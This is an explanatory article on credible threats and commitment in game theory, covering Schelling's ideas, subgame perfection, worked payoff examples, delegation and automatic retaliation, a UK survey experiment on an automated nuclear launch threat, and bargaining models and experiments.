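# Credible threats and commitment in standoffs: when a promise to harm or to hold back is believed

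## What a threat is, and why saying it is not enough

A threat is a statement that one will harm another party if it does not comply with a demand. People and states make threats in wage negotiations, lawsuits, robberies and nuclear standoffs. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, treats all of these as the same kind of move. It also uses the word more narrowly than everyday speech does, only for cases where carrying out the harm would also hurt the party making the threat. A union that strikes loses wages, and a state that goes to war loses soldiers. Once the other side has refused, carrying out the threat can no longer achieve its purpose, but the threatening party would still suffer the loss. A listener who sees this has reason to doubt the threat from the outset.

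The American economist Thomas Schelling wrote the classic analysis of credible threats in the 1950s, and most later work builds on it. The demander is the side that makes the threat, and the target is the side that must yield or refuse. A threat is credible if the target believes it because, when the time comes, the demander will have reason to carry it out or will be unable to do otherwise.

### Threats, warnings, promises and commitments

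*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) defines a threat as a speaker's assertion that it will do something it would plainly prefer not to do if the occasion arose. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is giving a warning, since she would want to call them anyway, but if she says she will shoot him, she is making a threat. A warning can also be disbelieved, because true information is not always easy to prove, but the speaker only has to show incentives that already exist. Schelling's earlier *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) makes the same distinction. A firm that says it will cut its price if a competitor does is reporting its own incentives, while a state that threatens massive retaliation for a small encroachment is announcing an act it would have no incentive to perform, before or after the encroachment.

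A promise offers a benefit in return for compliance. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, points out that a threat requires a sacrifice from its maker if it fails, while a promise requires one if it succeeds. Every threat also includes a promise that the harm will not follow if the target complies. This promise of restraint, or assurance, can be as hard to believe as the threat itself.

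A commitment is a step taken in advance that prevents or penalises acting differently later. Some writers use the word more loosely; Slantchev (2005), in *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment*, applies it to any pledge of future action. The narrower sense is more useful here because it separates the pledge from whatever makes it binding. In Schelling's account, an ordinary commitment fixes what one will do, while a threat fixes how one will react to what the other does. A threat therefore works only if the target moves first, or if the demander can get the target to bind itself in advance. A robber whose rich victim is carrying no cash has this problem. He could take a hostage and wait for payment, but then the victim has to believe that the hostage will be returned.

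### Deterrence and compellence

Some threats aim to prevent an act, which is deterrence, and others aim to force one. Schelling proposed the word "compellence" for the second kind in a later book, *Arms and Influence* (1966), because "coercion" covers both. He said the two differ in timing and in who has to move first. A side that wants to deter can lay a minefield and wait for the other side to act. To compel, a side usually has to start something that stops only when the other side acts, so the punishment often continues until the target complies, and the side making the demand must be able to bear it for that long. A driver who parks across a road is deterring, because the oncoming driver decides whether to collide. To make a parked car move by threatening to ram it, the oncoming driver has to go so fast that only the parked driver can still prevent the crash.

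A compellent threat without a deadline lets the target delay. Slantchev gives the example of Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, who said during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that he would wait for a Soviet answer until hell froze over. Waiting would have suited the Soviets, who needed time to make their missiles operational. A deterrent threat needs no deadline, but the target can gradually undermine it with "salami tactics", a series of steps each too small to trigger the response.

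### A worked example

The following case will serve throughout. The target holds an asset that is worth 40 to either side. The demander asks for it and says that it will inflict harm if the target refuses. The harm would cost the target 100, and inflicting it would cost the demander 10. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, and here the payoffs measure changes from the present state:

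- If the target yields, the demander has 40 and the target has −40.
- If the target refuses and the demander backs down, both have 0.
- If the target refuses and the demander inflicts the harm, the demander has −10 and the target has −100.

This is compellence, because the target must hand something over. The same arithmetic applies to deterrence if the target was about to take the asset and gives up 40 by holding off.

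Backward induction predicts the outcome by working out first what the last mover would do, and then what the mover before it, knowing this, would do. If the target refuses, the demander moves last. It gets −10 if it inflicts the harm and 0 if it backs down, so it backs down. The target can work this out before it moves. It therefore refuses, because its choice is between −40 for yielding and 0 for refusing, not between losing 40 and losing 100 as the demander's words suggest.

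The threat fails even though the harm is two and a half times what the target stands to lose by giving in. The target would yield at once if it believed the threat. The demander would lose only 10 by inflicting the harm, and even if it lost only 1, it would still do better to back down. This applies to a demander with exactly these payoffs and nothing else at stake. A demander that relishes revenge or has a reputation to protect has different payoffs, so one would have to redo the calculation.

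Slantchev describes a dynamic commitment problem, in which an actor has an interest today in committing to an act that it will have no interest in carrying out tomorrow. His example is the NATO doctrine of massive retaliation, under which the United States would answer a Soviet move into Western Europe with nuclear strikes on the Soviet homeland. The French doubted that the United States would accept a nuclear war for the sake of France, and eventually built their own nuclear weapons. The greater worry was that the Soviets might doubt it too.

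### Why an empty threat can look like an equilibrium

The standard tool for predicting play in a game is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by switching, given what the others do. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the usual justification. If everybody believed a prediction that was not a Nash equilibrium, at least one player would have a reason to depart from it, so it could not remain the general belief.

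The worked example shows that this test is too lenient. Suppose each side picks a complete plan in advance. The demander's plan includes what the demander will do if the target refuses. Each cell below gives the demander's payoff first.

| | Target yields | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Demander's plan: harm after refusal | 40, −40 | −10, −100 |
| Demander's plan: back down after refusal | 40, −40 | 0, 0 |

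Two of the four cells are Nash equilibria. One, at the bottom right, is the outcome of backward induction. The other is at the top left, where the demander plans to inflict harm and the target yields. Given that plan, the target prefers yielding, for −40, to refusing, for −100. Because the target yields, the demander never has to carry out its empty threat and gets 40 whatever it planned, so it gains nothing by changing the plan.

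The table no longer shows the order of the moves. John von Neumann, who founded modern game theory in 1928, argued that one can always reduce a game played over time (the "extensive form") to a one-shot choice of plans (the "normal form"). Myerson observes that this reduction tends to hide the credibility problem, which exists only because one decision comes after another.

The German economist Reinhard Selten fixed this problem in 1965. A subgame is what remains of a game from some point onward. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' plans form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In the example, the subgame after a refusal is a single choice between −10 and 0. Inflicting harm means choosing −10, so the equilibrium in the top-left cell is not subgame perfect. Backward induction is the same test for games like this one, which have a definite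 end and in which players see every move. Subgame perfection also covers games that have no last move or in which players move at the same time. The 1965 definition is enough for the simple standoff, but in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), Selten wrote that it did not remove every difficulty about the unreached parts of a game. He proposed a stricter concept and conceded that his earlier use of the word "perfect" had been premature.

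Schelling wrote as a critic of game theory and opened his 1960 book with a poor opinion of its practical use. Most game theorists of the 1950s worked with models that recorded only how much each group of players could secure by cooperating, which left out whether a player could bind itself. In a review written for a conference in Schelling's honour, Myerson argues that Schelling's examples showed game theorists what their field lacked. The occasion explains some of the review's warmth, but published work supports the argument. John Harsanyi first signalled an interest in noncooperative games in a 1961 footnote answering a criticism by Schelling. Selten remarked in 1964 that Schelling had raised questions about commitment which the cooperative approach assumed away, and published his own solution the following year. In a joint book of 1988, Harsanyi and Selten credited Schelling with first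 pointing out how much depends on whether a player can make firm commitments.

### How much must depend on the target's answer

So far the target has known for certain what would follow a refusal. Usually it can only guess. Let *p* be the probability of harm if it refuses and *r* the probability of harm if it complies. Refusing then costs the target 100*p* on average. Yielding costs it the asset and whatever risk of harm remains, 40 + 100*r*. It yields only if

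100*p* > 40 + 100*r*, that is, if *p* − *r* > 0.4.

The conditionality of a threat is the difference *p* − *r*. An ordinary demander's threat has none, because it would not give up 10 to inflict harm after either refusal or compliance, so *p* and *r* are both zero. Frightening the target does not help if the target fears harm whichever answer it gives. Suppose a demander is certain to strike after a refusal but also has a 70 per cent chance of striking after compliance. The target expects to lose 100 by refusing and 110 by yielding, so it refuses, keeps the asset and is struck. A much milder demander, who strikes half the time after a refusal and never after compliance, gets the asset, because the target expects to lose 50 by refusing and only 40 by yielding. Why *r* might be high, particularly when the demander is strong, is a separate problem.

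Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, makes the same point about states. The deterrent value of a threat, he writes, is proportional to the probability that a state would carry it out if provoked, minus the probability that it would do so unprovoked. He therefore argues against the idea that a state gains by being unpredictable. Keeping the time and place of a strike secret is sensible because it stops the adversary from parrying, but vagueness about *whether* a strike would follow, and after what, tends to bring the two probabilities closer together, which weakens the threat. Myerson allows that a state may want others to think it indifferent to the costs of war, a sort of "rational craziness", but that raises the first probability by making a response to provocation more certain.

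The threshold of 0.4 is the stake divided by the harm, 40 over 100. A harm of 1,000 would lower it to 0.04, while a harm below 40 could never move the target, however reliable the demander. Schelling argued that a threat's size is not a drawback in itself, because a threat large enough to succeed never has to be carried out. A threat is too large only when its size makes it hard to believe, as with long imprisonment for overtime parking. A bigger harm therefore lowers the threshold but may also lower *p*.

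### Must the threat hurt the target more?

The worked example suggests that a threat is not plausible merely because carrying it out would hurt the target more than the demander. The harm there would be ten times greater for the target, who still refuses. Many people have the intuition that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the target more. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa took this view in their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*, where they characterised threats with the phrase "This will hurt you more than it hurts me."

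A threat can also work when carrying it out would hurt the side making it more than the target. Slantchev shows this with a stylised version of the Cuban crisis in which war is twice as bad for the United States as for the Soviet Union. The Americans impose a blockade. If the Soviets respect it, they lose 2. If they run it, the Americans must either fight, in which case the United States loses 10 and the Soviet Union loses 5, or give way, in which case the United States loses 15. By backward induction, the Americans would fight, since 10 is a smaller loss than 15. The Soviets would therefore lose 5 by running the blockade and only 2 by respecting it, so they respect it. Each side compares only its own outcomes, so the American loss from war matters only for whether the Americans would really fight.

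Schelling had argued the same in 1960, and also explained why Luce and Raiffa's own example seemed to support their view. One of their two players had no plausible threat to make, but this was because that player won whether it moved first, second or at the same time as the other, and so had no use for a threat. Schelling's earlier essay gives the everyday example of a driver who threatens to smash an old car with a new one. The threat may well succeed if the other driver believes it.

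Schelling saw some truth in the "hurt-more" view when a threat might fail. Suppose the demander has made itself unable to back down, but the target may still refuse, by mistake or because the message never arrived. Let the chance of this be *q*. In the worked example, the demander then gains 40 with probability 1 − *q* and loses 10 with probability *q*, so the threat is worth making as long as *q* is below 0.8. If the demander would lose 360 by inflicting the harm, the limit would drop to 0.1. Of two demanders who run the same risk of error, the one that would suffer more from carrying out its threat may therefore be the one that doesn't make it. But Schelling didn't think this rescued the view as a general rule. Under such a rule, threats of price wars and lawsuits, and most of the threats by which a society enforces its criminal law, would make no sense.

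## Giving up the freedom to back down

The demander in the worked example fails because the target knows the demander is free to back down. In "An Essay on Bargaining", Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by making its own later options fewer or worse. "The power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself", he wrote. In 1993, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he traced the idea to graduate school, when he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory but not the book itself. He then spent five years on foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing examples of it.

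Giving up the freedom to back down can strengthen a bargainer's position. Extra options cannot hurt someone who is choosing alone and can ignore the bad ones, but in bargaining the other side considers those options too. Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, quotes Schelling's case of American officials negotiating aid with allied governments. If the officials are free to make the best deal they can, the allies expect them to concede rather than let the talks fail. If Congress has fixed the terms by law and will not meet again in time to change them, the officials' position holds, even though the agreement is worth as much to them as before.

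### Ways to bind oneself

A demander can destroy its means of retreat. In the example, this removes the option of backing down for a payoff of 0, so after a refusal the demander can only carry out the threat, for a payoff of −10. The target must then choose between losing 40 by yielding and losing 100 by refusing, so it yields. The demander collects 40 without inflicting the harm. Slantchev cites Hernán Cortés, who beached his ships in Mexico so that his soldiers could not withdraw, and Japanese pilots late in the Second World War who carried only enough fuel to reach the American ships. He counts the euro as a milder case, since leaving the currency is possible but so expensive that members accept painful decisions to stay in.

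The same reasoning is an argument against cutting off the other side's retreat. Xenophon, who marched across Persia with a Greek army, observed that one should leave an enemy a way out, because the enemy will take it when the fighting gets hard. Slantchev notes that the Trojans in the *Iliad* make this mistake when they keep trying to burn the Greeks' ships, since losing the ships would have forced the Greeks to stay and fight. A demander gains nothing from its threat if it prevents the target from handing over the asset, however firmly it has committed itself.

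Staking money on keeping a promise leaves a person free to back down but makes it expensive. Schelling imagined a man who values a house at $20,000 and wants to buy it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would normally leave him $3,000 better off than not buying, but with the bet it leaves him $2,000 worse off. A seller who sees the bet knows that he will not go higher. The stake has to be at least $4,000, the most he could gain by breaking his word, and the third party must be unwilling to release him.

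In the worked example, the demander loses 10 by inflicting the harm. If it forfeits a sum *F* for backing down after a refusal, it inflicts the harm only if *F* is greater than 10. A stake of 11 is enough to win the asset, and the demander never pays it. A stake of 9 is worse than none, because the target expects the demander to back down and lose 9 rather than 10. The target therefore refuses, and the demander forfeits the 9. A careful demander would stake a good deal more than 10 because the target may overestimate the demander's loss from inflicting the harm. If the target thinks that loss is 25, it will believe the threat only if the stake is above 25. Leaders who make threats in public stake their reputations in a similar way, though no contract states how much they would lose by backing down.

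Delegation gives the last decision to someone with different payoffs. Carrying out the threat costs the demander 10, but an agent who bears none of that cost, and who would lose his job for disobeying, will follow a fixed instruction to inflict the harm after a refusal. This fails if the demander can still countermand the instruction, since it would do so to save the 10. According to Slantchev, the French long considered giving their military control over nuclear weapons, and there were serious proposals to let the Germans control NATO's nuclear weapons in Europe, because an invader would more readily believe that Germans would use them. The experimental evidence is limited but favourable. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, cite a 2001 experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy in which sending a delegate whose incentives were visible to the other side helped the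 sender, whether the sender was making the offer or answering it.

Automatic retaliation removes the human decision. If a machine inflicts the harm whenever it detects a refusal, *p*, the probability of harm after a refusal, rises to 1, however much retaliating hurts the machine's owner. Ordinary trade policy can work the same way, when a country's procedures automatically impose tariffs if another country subsidises its exports. The weakness of automatic retaliation is that it depends on accurate detection. Slantchev argues that a warning system sensitive enough to catch a real attack will sometimes react to something innocent, such as a satellite falling into the atmosphere.

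A false alarm harms a target that has complied, so it raises *r*. If its probability is *a*, the target in the example still yields as long as 1 − *a* is greater than 0.4, so *a* can be anything below 60 per cent. The demander gains 40 from compliance and loses an average of 10*a* to false alarms, which is small by comparison. But if the demander would lose 1,000 from the harm, as in a nuclear exchange, the machine is worth having only if *a* is below 4 per cent.

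*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a Soviet system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter, that came close to such a machine. Once switched on, it monitored sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and then checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If it found none, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. A person still had to launch, so Dead Hand combined automation with delegation.

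### How a commitment fails

Each of these devices works only if the demander binds itself before the target moves, the target sees and understands what the demander has done, and the commitment is hard to undo.

Whether giving up the freedom to back down helps the demander depends on who commits first. Suppose the target acts first and signs away its right to hand over the asset. If the demander then gives up its freedom to back down, it gets −10 and the target gets −100. Both would have stayed at 0 if the demander had kept that freedom. If the demander had committed a day earlier, before the target did, it would have gained 40.

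Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* shows what happens when the target does not know about the commitment. The Soviet Union has built a doomsday device that an atomic explosion on its territory will set off, but has not told the Americans. A secret device gives the target no new reason to comply, so the target in the example still refuses, and the device inflicts the harm. The demander gains nothing from the device, which turns a harmless failure into the worst outcome on the list.

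An announcement may not be enough either. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that if fighting broke out over Berlin, Soviet rockets would fly automatically, but a leader without any such system could have said the same. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state might demonstrate or test its system to make the claim more believable. A target may also doubt a constraint that is real. Slantchev points out that a leader used to absolute power may not believe that Congress restricts an American president, and will then press for a concession the president cannot make. The target needs some means of checking, such as inspection, intelligence or, for software, a look at the code.

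The American aid officials' position is firm only while Congress cannot change the law. If Congress meets next week, the allies can wait until then. An override switch weakens an automatic system's threat in the same way. Schwartz and Horowitz concede that some human choice remains, since people would have to design the system, activate it and perhaps decide not to override it.

The demander needs to give up the power to back down after a refusal but keep the power to hold back after compliance. During the Cold War, the United States kept a large part of its bomber force in the air. Slantchev describes the danger of letting the bombers fly on to their targets unless they received a cancellation. If communications failed, they would start a war over a crisis that diplomats had already settled. Under the "fail-safe" procedure, the bombers therefore flew to holding points outside Soviet territory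 and went home unless they received an explicit order to attack.

One can compare the two rules using the conditionality of the threat, *p* − *r*. Suppose the commander is certain to send the right order, so that the only doubt is whether the line works, and let *f* be the probability that it fails:

- If the bombers attack unless recalled, harm is certain after a refusal and follows compliance with probability *f*. The conditionality is 1 − *f*.
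- If the bombers return unless ordered to attack, harm follows a refusal with probability 1 − *f* and never follows compliance. The conditionality is again 1 − *f*.

If the line fails only by chance, the fail-safe rule is safer and the threat is just as strong. But if the target can cut the line itself, the fail-safe rule weakens the threat, because the target could refuse the demand and jam the signal to escape the bombers. Under the other rule, jamming the signal would bring on the attack.

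### Whether people believe an automatic threat

There is no historical record of states using automated launch systems to coerce each other, so Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, he has announced that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order. To measure the threat's credibility, the researchers asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft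 against its forces. To measure its effectiveness, they asked whether Britain should help NATO do so.

The first experiment, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public. Those who read about the automatic system put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher on average than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line (20 per cent against 10.9 per cent). Even so, support for crossing it was between 42 and 47 per cent. The second experiment, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, left out the sentence about who would make the final decision, since a real system might include an override. Respondents again found the automatic threat more credible, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

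In October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament read both versions in random order. They had first read a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear use. An earlier version of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, gives their average answers:

| | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
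| Opposition to crossing the line (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental use if NATO does not cross it | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs found the automatic threat no more credible than the one that left the decision to Putin, yet support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower under it, a difference of roughly ten MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can reason with a computer, or may have thought that retreat would be easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but they differ from Schelling's, in which the target yields because it thinks the harm is more likely. In an article for War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy website, they reported that MPs and the public combined found the automatic threat more credible, which hides the difference between the two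 groups.

The answers about accidents raise a further doubt. In the first experiment, automation raised the public's estimate of the chance of a mistaken launch, with NATO respecting the line, by over 13 points, at least as much as it raised the estimate for a launch after NATO crossed it. Both *p* and *r* rose, but the gap between them did not grow, so the threat became no more conditional. Among MPs the gap was 12.2 points when Putin would decide and 10.9 when the system was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of an accident might still push a target to back down. That would happen only if backing down made an accident less likely, for instance because Russia would then switch the system off.

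Respondents in the experiments were also told that the system existed and was running, which is what a real target would find hardest to establish. The results are therefore better evidence of how people react to a commitment they believe is real than of whether a state could convince them that it is.

### When both sides can commit

So far only the demander has had a device. In many standoffs each side is demander and target at once, as in Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A crisis game that Slantchev uses to illustrate burning bridges has this structure. The payoffs of side A come first:

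| | B holds back | B escalates |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A escalates | 1, −1 | −5, −5 |

In two Nash equilibria, one side escalates and the other holds back. In a third, each side chooses at random, which it will do only if both options are worth the same to it. Against an opponent who escalates with probability *e*, escalating is worth 1 − 6*e* and holding back is worth −*e*. These are equal when *e* is one fifth. Both sides then escalate at once 4 per cent of the time, and each side's expected value is −0.2.

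If B can visibly destroy its option of holding back before A chooses, A gets −1 by holding back and −5 otherwise. A therefore holds back, and B gets 1. This is the simplest form of Schelling's point, and it depends on B being the only side that can commit itself this way.

Suppose instead that both sides can burn their bridges and must decide at the same moment. If both do, each loses 5. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If neither does, they play the original game, which is worth −0.2 to each in the equilibrium where both choose at random. The choice of whether to commit is now itself a game of Chicken, and it also has equilibria in which only one side commits. In the equilibrium where both decide at random whether to commit, each does so with probability 3/13, or about 23 per cent. The probability of disaster rises from 4 per cent to 1/13, or about 7.7 per cent. Each side's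 expected payoff falls to about −0.38, so both would be better off if neither could burn its bridges.

Sometimes a shared expectation settles who gives way. Myerson describes two people who can each claim an asset worth 99 and who each lose 1 if they fight over it. If both believe the asset belongs to one of them, that person claims it, the other defers, and neither has a reason to act differently. Without such a belief, in equilibrium each claims it with probability 0.99, so they almost always fight, and on average neither gains anything.

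In 1982, the economist Vincent Crawford used Schelling's idea to explain why bargainers sometimes fail to reach a deal that would benefit both. In his model, two sides dividing something of value can commit themselves to demands at the same time. Each then learns privately how much it would lose by retreating from its own demand, and decides whether to stand firm. Having a lot to lose by retreating helps a side if its opponent can still retreat with little loss, but is ruinous if the opponent is stuck as well. Rational bargainers may both take the risk of committing, and sometimes both end up stuck with incompatible demands.

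In 2008, Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen published a model in which each side either attempts a commitment, which may fail, or waits. As Chlaß and Miettinen summarise the result, there is a unique equilibrium, in which both sides try to commit to taking everything. To see why, suppose two sides are dividing an asset worth 40, which neither gets without an agreement, and each attempt to commit succeeds with probability *q*. If neither has committed, they take 20 each. If only one has committed, it takes all 40, because the other prefers nothing to a fight it cannot win. If both have committed, both get nothing.

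- If the opponent waits, waiting is worth 20 and attempting is worth 40*q* + 20(1 − *q*), or 20(1 + *q*).
- If the opponent attempts, waiting is worth 20(1 − *q*) and attempting is worth 40*q*(1 − *q*) + 20(1 − *q*)², or 20(1 − *q*²).

Attempting is better in both cases whenever *q* is strictly between 0 and 1, provided the attempt itself costs little. So both attempt, and the chance of impasse is *q*². When *q* is one half, they fail to agree a quarter of the time and each gets an average of 15, whereas each would get 20 if both waited. When *q* is 0.9, they fail 81 per cent of the time and each gets an average of 3.8.

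If commitments never fail, attempting one against an opponent who is sure to commit gains nothing, so even a small cost makes it better to wait. One side can then take the whole asset. A working paper by Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) concluded that efficient compromise is out of reach even if the sides can pay each other, and that the only alternative to costly conflict is therefore for one party to have authority over the other. The small version of the model also has an equilibrium in which neither side reliably gives way. If an attempt costs 1, each side attempts with probability 0.95, and they reach impasse about nine times in ten.

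These results depend on how hard it is to retreat and on who knows this. Chlaß and Miettinen point to models by Abhinay Muthoo and others in which both sides know exactly how much each would lose by backing down. In those models, the bargainers always agree, and commitment affects only how they divide the gains. Treating *q* as a fixed number is also questionable, because a demand for everything gives the opponent no reason to retreat and so helps to commit it. A bargainer who understood this would ask for less, leaving the opponent something to retreat to.

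In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments wear off at random. The two sides begin with incompatible demands and hold out until one commitment lapses, so agreement is delayed but not permanently lost, and the terms are more equal when commitments lapse quickly. With more than two bargainers, the outcome also depends on the voting rule. According to *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, a wasteful equilibrium always exists if everyone must agree, but every equilibrium is efficient under majority rule, because a majority can leave out a member who has committed to asking for too much.

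In a laboratory experiment, people committed to less greedy demands than the theory predicts. Chlaß and Miettinen had 288 students in Jena divide 12 euros in pairs, over 16 rounds with a new partner each time. One player proposed a division and the other accepted or rejected it. Rejection left the proposer with 2 euros and the responder with nothing. In two of the three versions, responders could first commit to a minimum they would accept. A purely self-interested responder should have committed to 10, leaving the proposer no better off than after a rejection. The average commitment was about 6.4, and nobody committed to 10. When both players could commit at once, most settled on half, and in the late rounds nearly all pairs reached agreement. Chlaß and Miettinen think that players held back partly because a greedy commitment takes away the other person's opportunities and invites retaliation.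 Many standoffs have no compromise as obvious as an equal split of 12 euros.

In an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), responders chose both a minimum offer and their own penalty for accepting less. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was high enough to bind, but many responders set it too low. They made the same mistake as someone who stakes 9 on carrying out a threat when doing so would lose them 10. Telling responders about the proposer's own commitment did not change what they did, even though both players would lose if their commitments were incompatible.

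## Threats that raise the risk of disaster

A demander is unlikely to bind itself to a threat that would ruin it. Suppose that carrying out the harm in the worked example would reduce the demander's payoff by 200 instead of 10. The asset is worth 40, but a commitment the demander could not undo would leave it with −200 if the target refused by mistake. Without the commitment, the target expects it to back down. Nuclear-armed states are in this position whenever they quarrel over something less than survival. Schelling argued that a side can still threaten to make a disaster more likely, even if it would never choose the disaster. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance".

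### Running a risk and causing the harm

This demander would never choose to cause the harm after a refusal, but might choose to risk it. Suppose the demander can take a step that creates a 10 per cent chance of disaster for both sides and, if no disaster follows, leaves the target free to yield. The demander loses 20 on average from this risk. The step is worth taking if the target yields more than 56 per cent of the time when disaster is avoided.

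A threat that raises the risk of disaster works only if the outcome is really beyond the demander's control, so that even he cannot be sure what will happen. Schelling pointed out that someone who says he *may* retaliate has admitted that he is free not to, and his opponent can guess which he would prefer. A man in a rowing boat who says he will capsize it unless his companion rows will not be believed, but he is more persuasive if he rocks the boat until it might tip over. Between states, the uncertainty comes from false alarms, misread intentions, subordinates who exceed their orders and governments that have to decide in a hurry.

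Slantchev illustrates the difference with a modified game of chess. A disaster, worse for both players than losing, occurs when one player's knight and the other's queen are both across the middle of the board. If the disaster is automatic, it never happens, because whoever crosses first leaves the other player to choose between disaster and staying put. If instead a referee rolls a die at each move while both pieces are across, and declares a disaster only on a six, the second player can cross as well and wait for the first to lose his nerve.

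A party trying to compel another often has to start running the risk before the other can comply, so the risk has to be small. Schelling imagined a hitchhiker pulling a gun on a driver. The driver accelerates to a dangerous speed and demands that the hitchhiker throw the gun out of the window, though they might crash before he throws it. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to skid off the road at sixty, the driver would have no usable threat.

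Schelling thought that limited wars put pressure on great powers in the same way. Even a force too small to win can make a larger war more likely by fighting. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* develops this idea in a model where two states dispute an asset, but neither would deliberately launch a nuclear strike over it. They may still fight a conventional war, which could turn nuclear. Conventional forces therefore affect both who would win and how dangerous the fighting would be.

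### How much risk each side will bear

A side's critical risk is the highest probability of disaster it would accept rather than yield. Let *k* be the probability of disaster if it stands firm, and suppose that otherwise it wins. Standing firm is then worth (1 − *k*) times the value of winning plus *k* times the value of disaster. This equals the value of yielding when *k* is

(value of winning − value of yielding) / (value of winning − value of disaster).

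| | Winning | Yielding | Disaster | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | −40 | −100 | 40/100 = 0.4 |
| Demander who would lose 10 | 40 | 0 | −10 | 40/50 = 0.8 |
| Demander who would lose 200 | 40 | 0 | −200 | 40/240 ≈ 0.17 |

Only the first demander can outlast the target. The second would give up once the risk of disaster passed 17 per cent, while the target would stand firm up to 40 per cent.

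The formula assumes that standing firm ends in either victory or disaster, with no compromise. It also treats the risk as a single gamble, but in a crisis that unfolds in steps, a side that has survived one risk will consider only whether the next is worth taking. A demander with a critical risk of 17 per cent might accept a 10 per cent risk three times, each time expecting the target to yield afterwards, and so run a total risk of 27 per cent.

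The payoffs are also hard to know. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, stressed this in a 1959 lecture. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) concluded that successful blackmail is an art outside the scope of logic, because estimates of payoffs and risks are subjective.

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) applied critical risk to the fear of surprise attack. A state's critical risk is then the probability of being attacked at which it is indifferent between waiting and striking first. The formula has the same form, with continued peace in place of winning, striking first in place of yielding, and being struck first as the disaster. If peace is worth 0, striking first −60 and being struck first −100, the critical risk is 0.6. If the enemy's missiles are so exposed that the value of striking first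 rises to −10, the critical risk falls to 0.1, and an ambiguous radar signal might be enough to start a war.

Ellsberg therefore wanted American weapons that were hard to destroy, such as missiles on submarines. He objected to putting slow, fixed missiles in Europe because they would have made being struck first much worse for the Soviets while doing little to make a Soviet first strike less attractive. This would have lowered the Soviet critical risk. A high critical risk makes a side harder to intimidate in a contest of nerves, but in this setting it makes war less likely.

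### When neither side knows the other's limit

If both sides knew both critical risks, the side with the lower one would usually give way at once, and nobody would run any risk. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987), by the political scientist Robert Powell, models crises in which they do not know. It concerns mutually assured destruction, in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. The sides take turns choosing whether to give way or escalate, and each escalation raises the chance that the crisis gets out of control. Each side knows its own resolve but can only estimate the other's. It revises that estimate when the other escalates, since a side with little resolve is less likely to do so.

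Several earlier analyses had concluded that the side with the greatest resolve would prevail. Powell found that this is not always true when resolve is private information. Slantchev's explanation is that a less resolved side can bluff.

In a small game based on the worked example, there is a 40 per cent chance that the demander is tough and would lose only 10 in a disaster, and a 60 per cent chance that it is weak and would lose 200. The target would lose 100 and does not know which type of demander it faces. If the target refuses the demand, the demander can back down or take a first step that carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster. If no disaster occurs, the target can yield or refuse again. After a second refusal, the demander can back down or take a second step that carries a 60 per cent risk. If it takes that step and no disaster occurs, it seizes the asset.

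- The second step is worth 0.4 × 40 − 0.6 × 10 = 10 to a tough demander, which takes it.
- The same step is worth 0.4 × 40 − 0.6 × 200 = −104 to a weak demander, which backs down.
- Refusing a second time costs the target 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76 against a tough demander and nothing against a weak one. Yielding costs it 40, so it yields if it puts the chance that the demander is tough above 40/76, or about 53 per cent.

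If weak demanders never took the first step, the target would treat that step as proof of toughness and yield, so a weak demander would gain by bluffing. The target would learn nothing from the step if weak demanders always took it. It would still put the chance of toughness at 40 per cent and refuse. In equilibrium, a weak demander takes the first step 60 per cent of the time, and the target then yields five times in nine. The weak demander gets the asset 30 per cent of the time, although its critical risk is 0.17 and the target's is 0.4. It also causes a disaster 6 per cent of the time.

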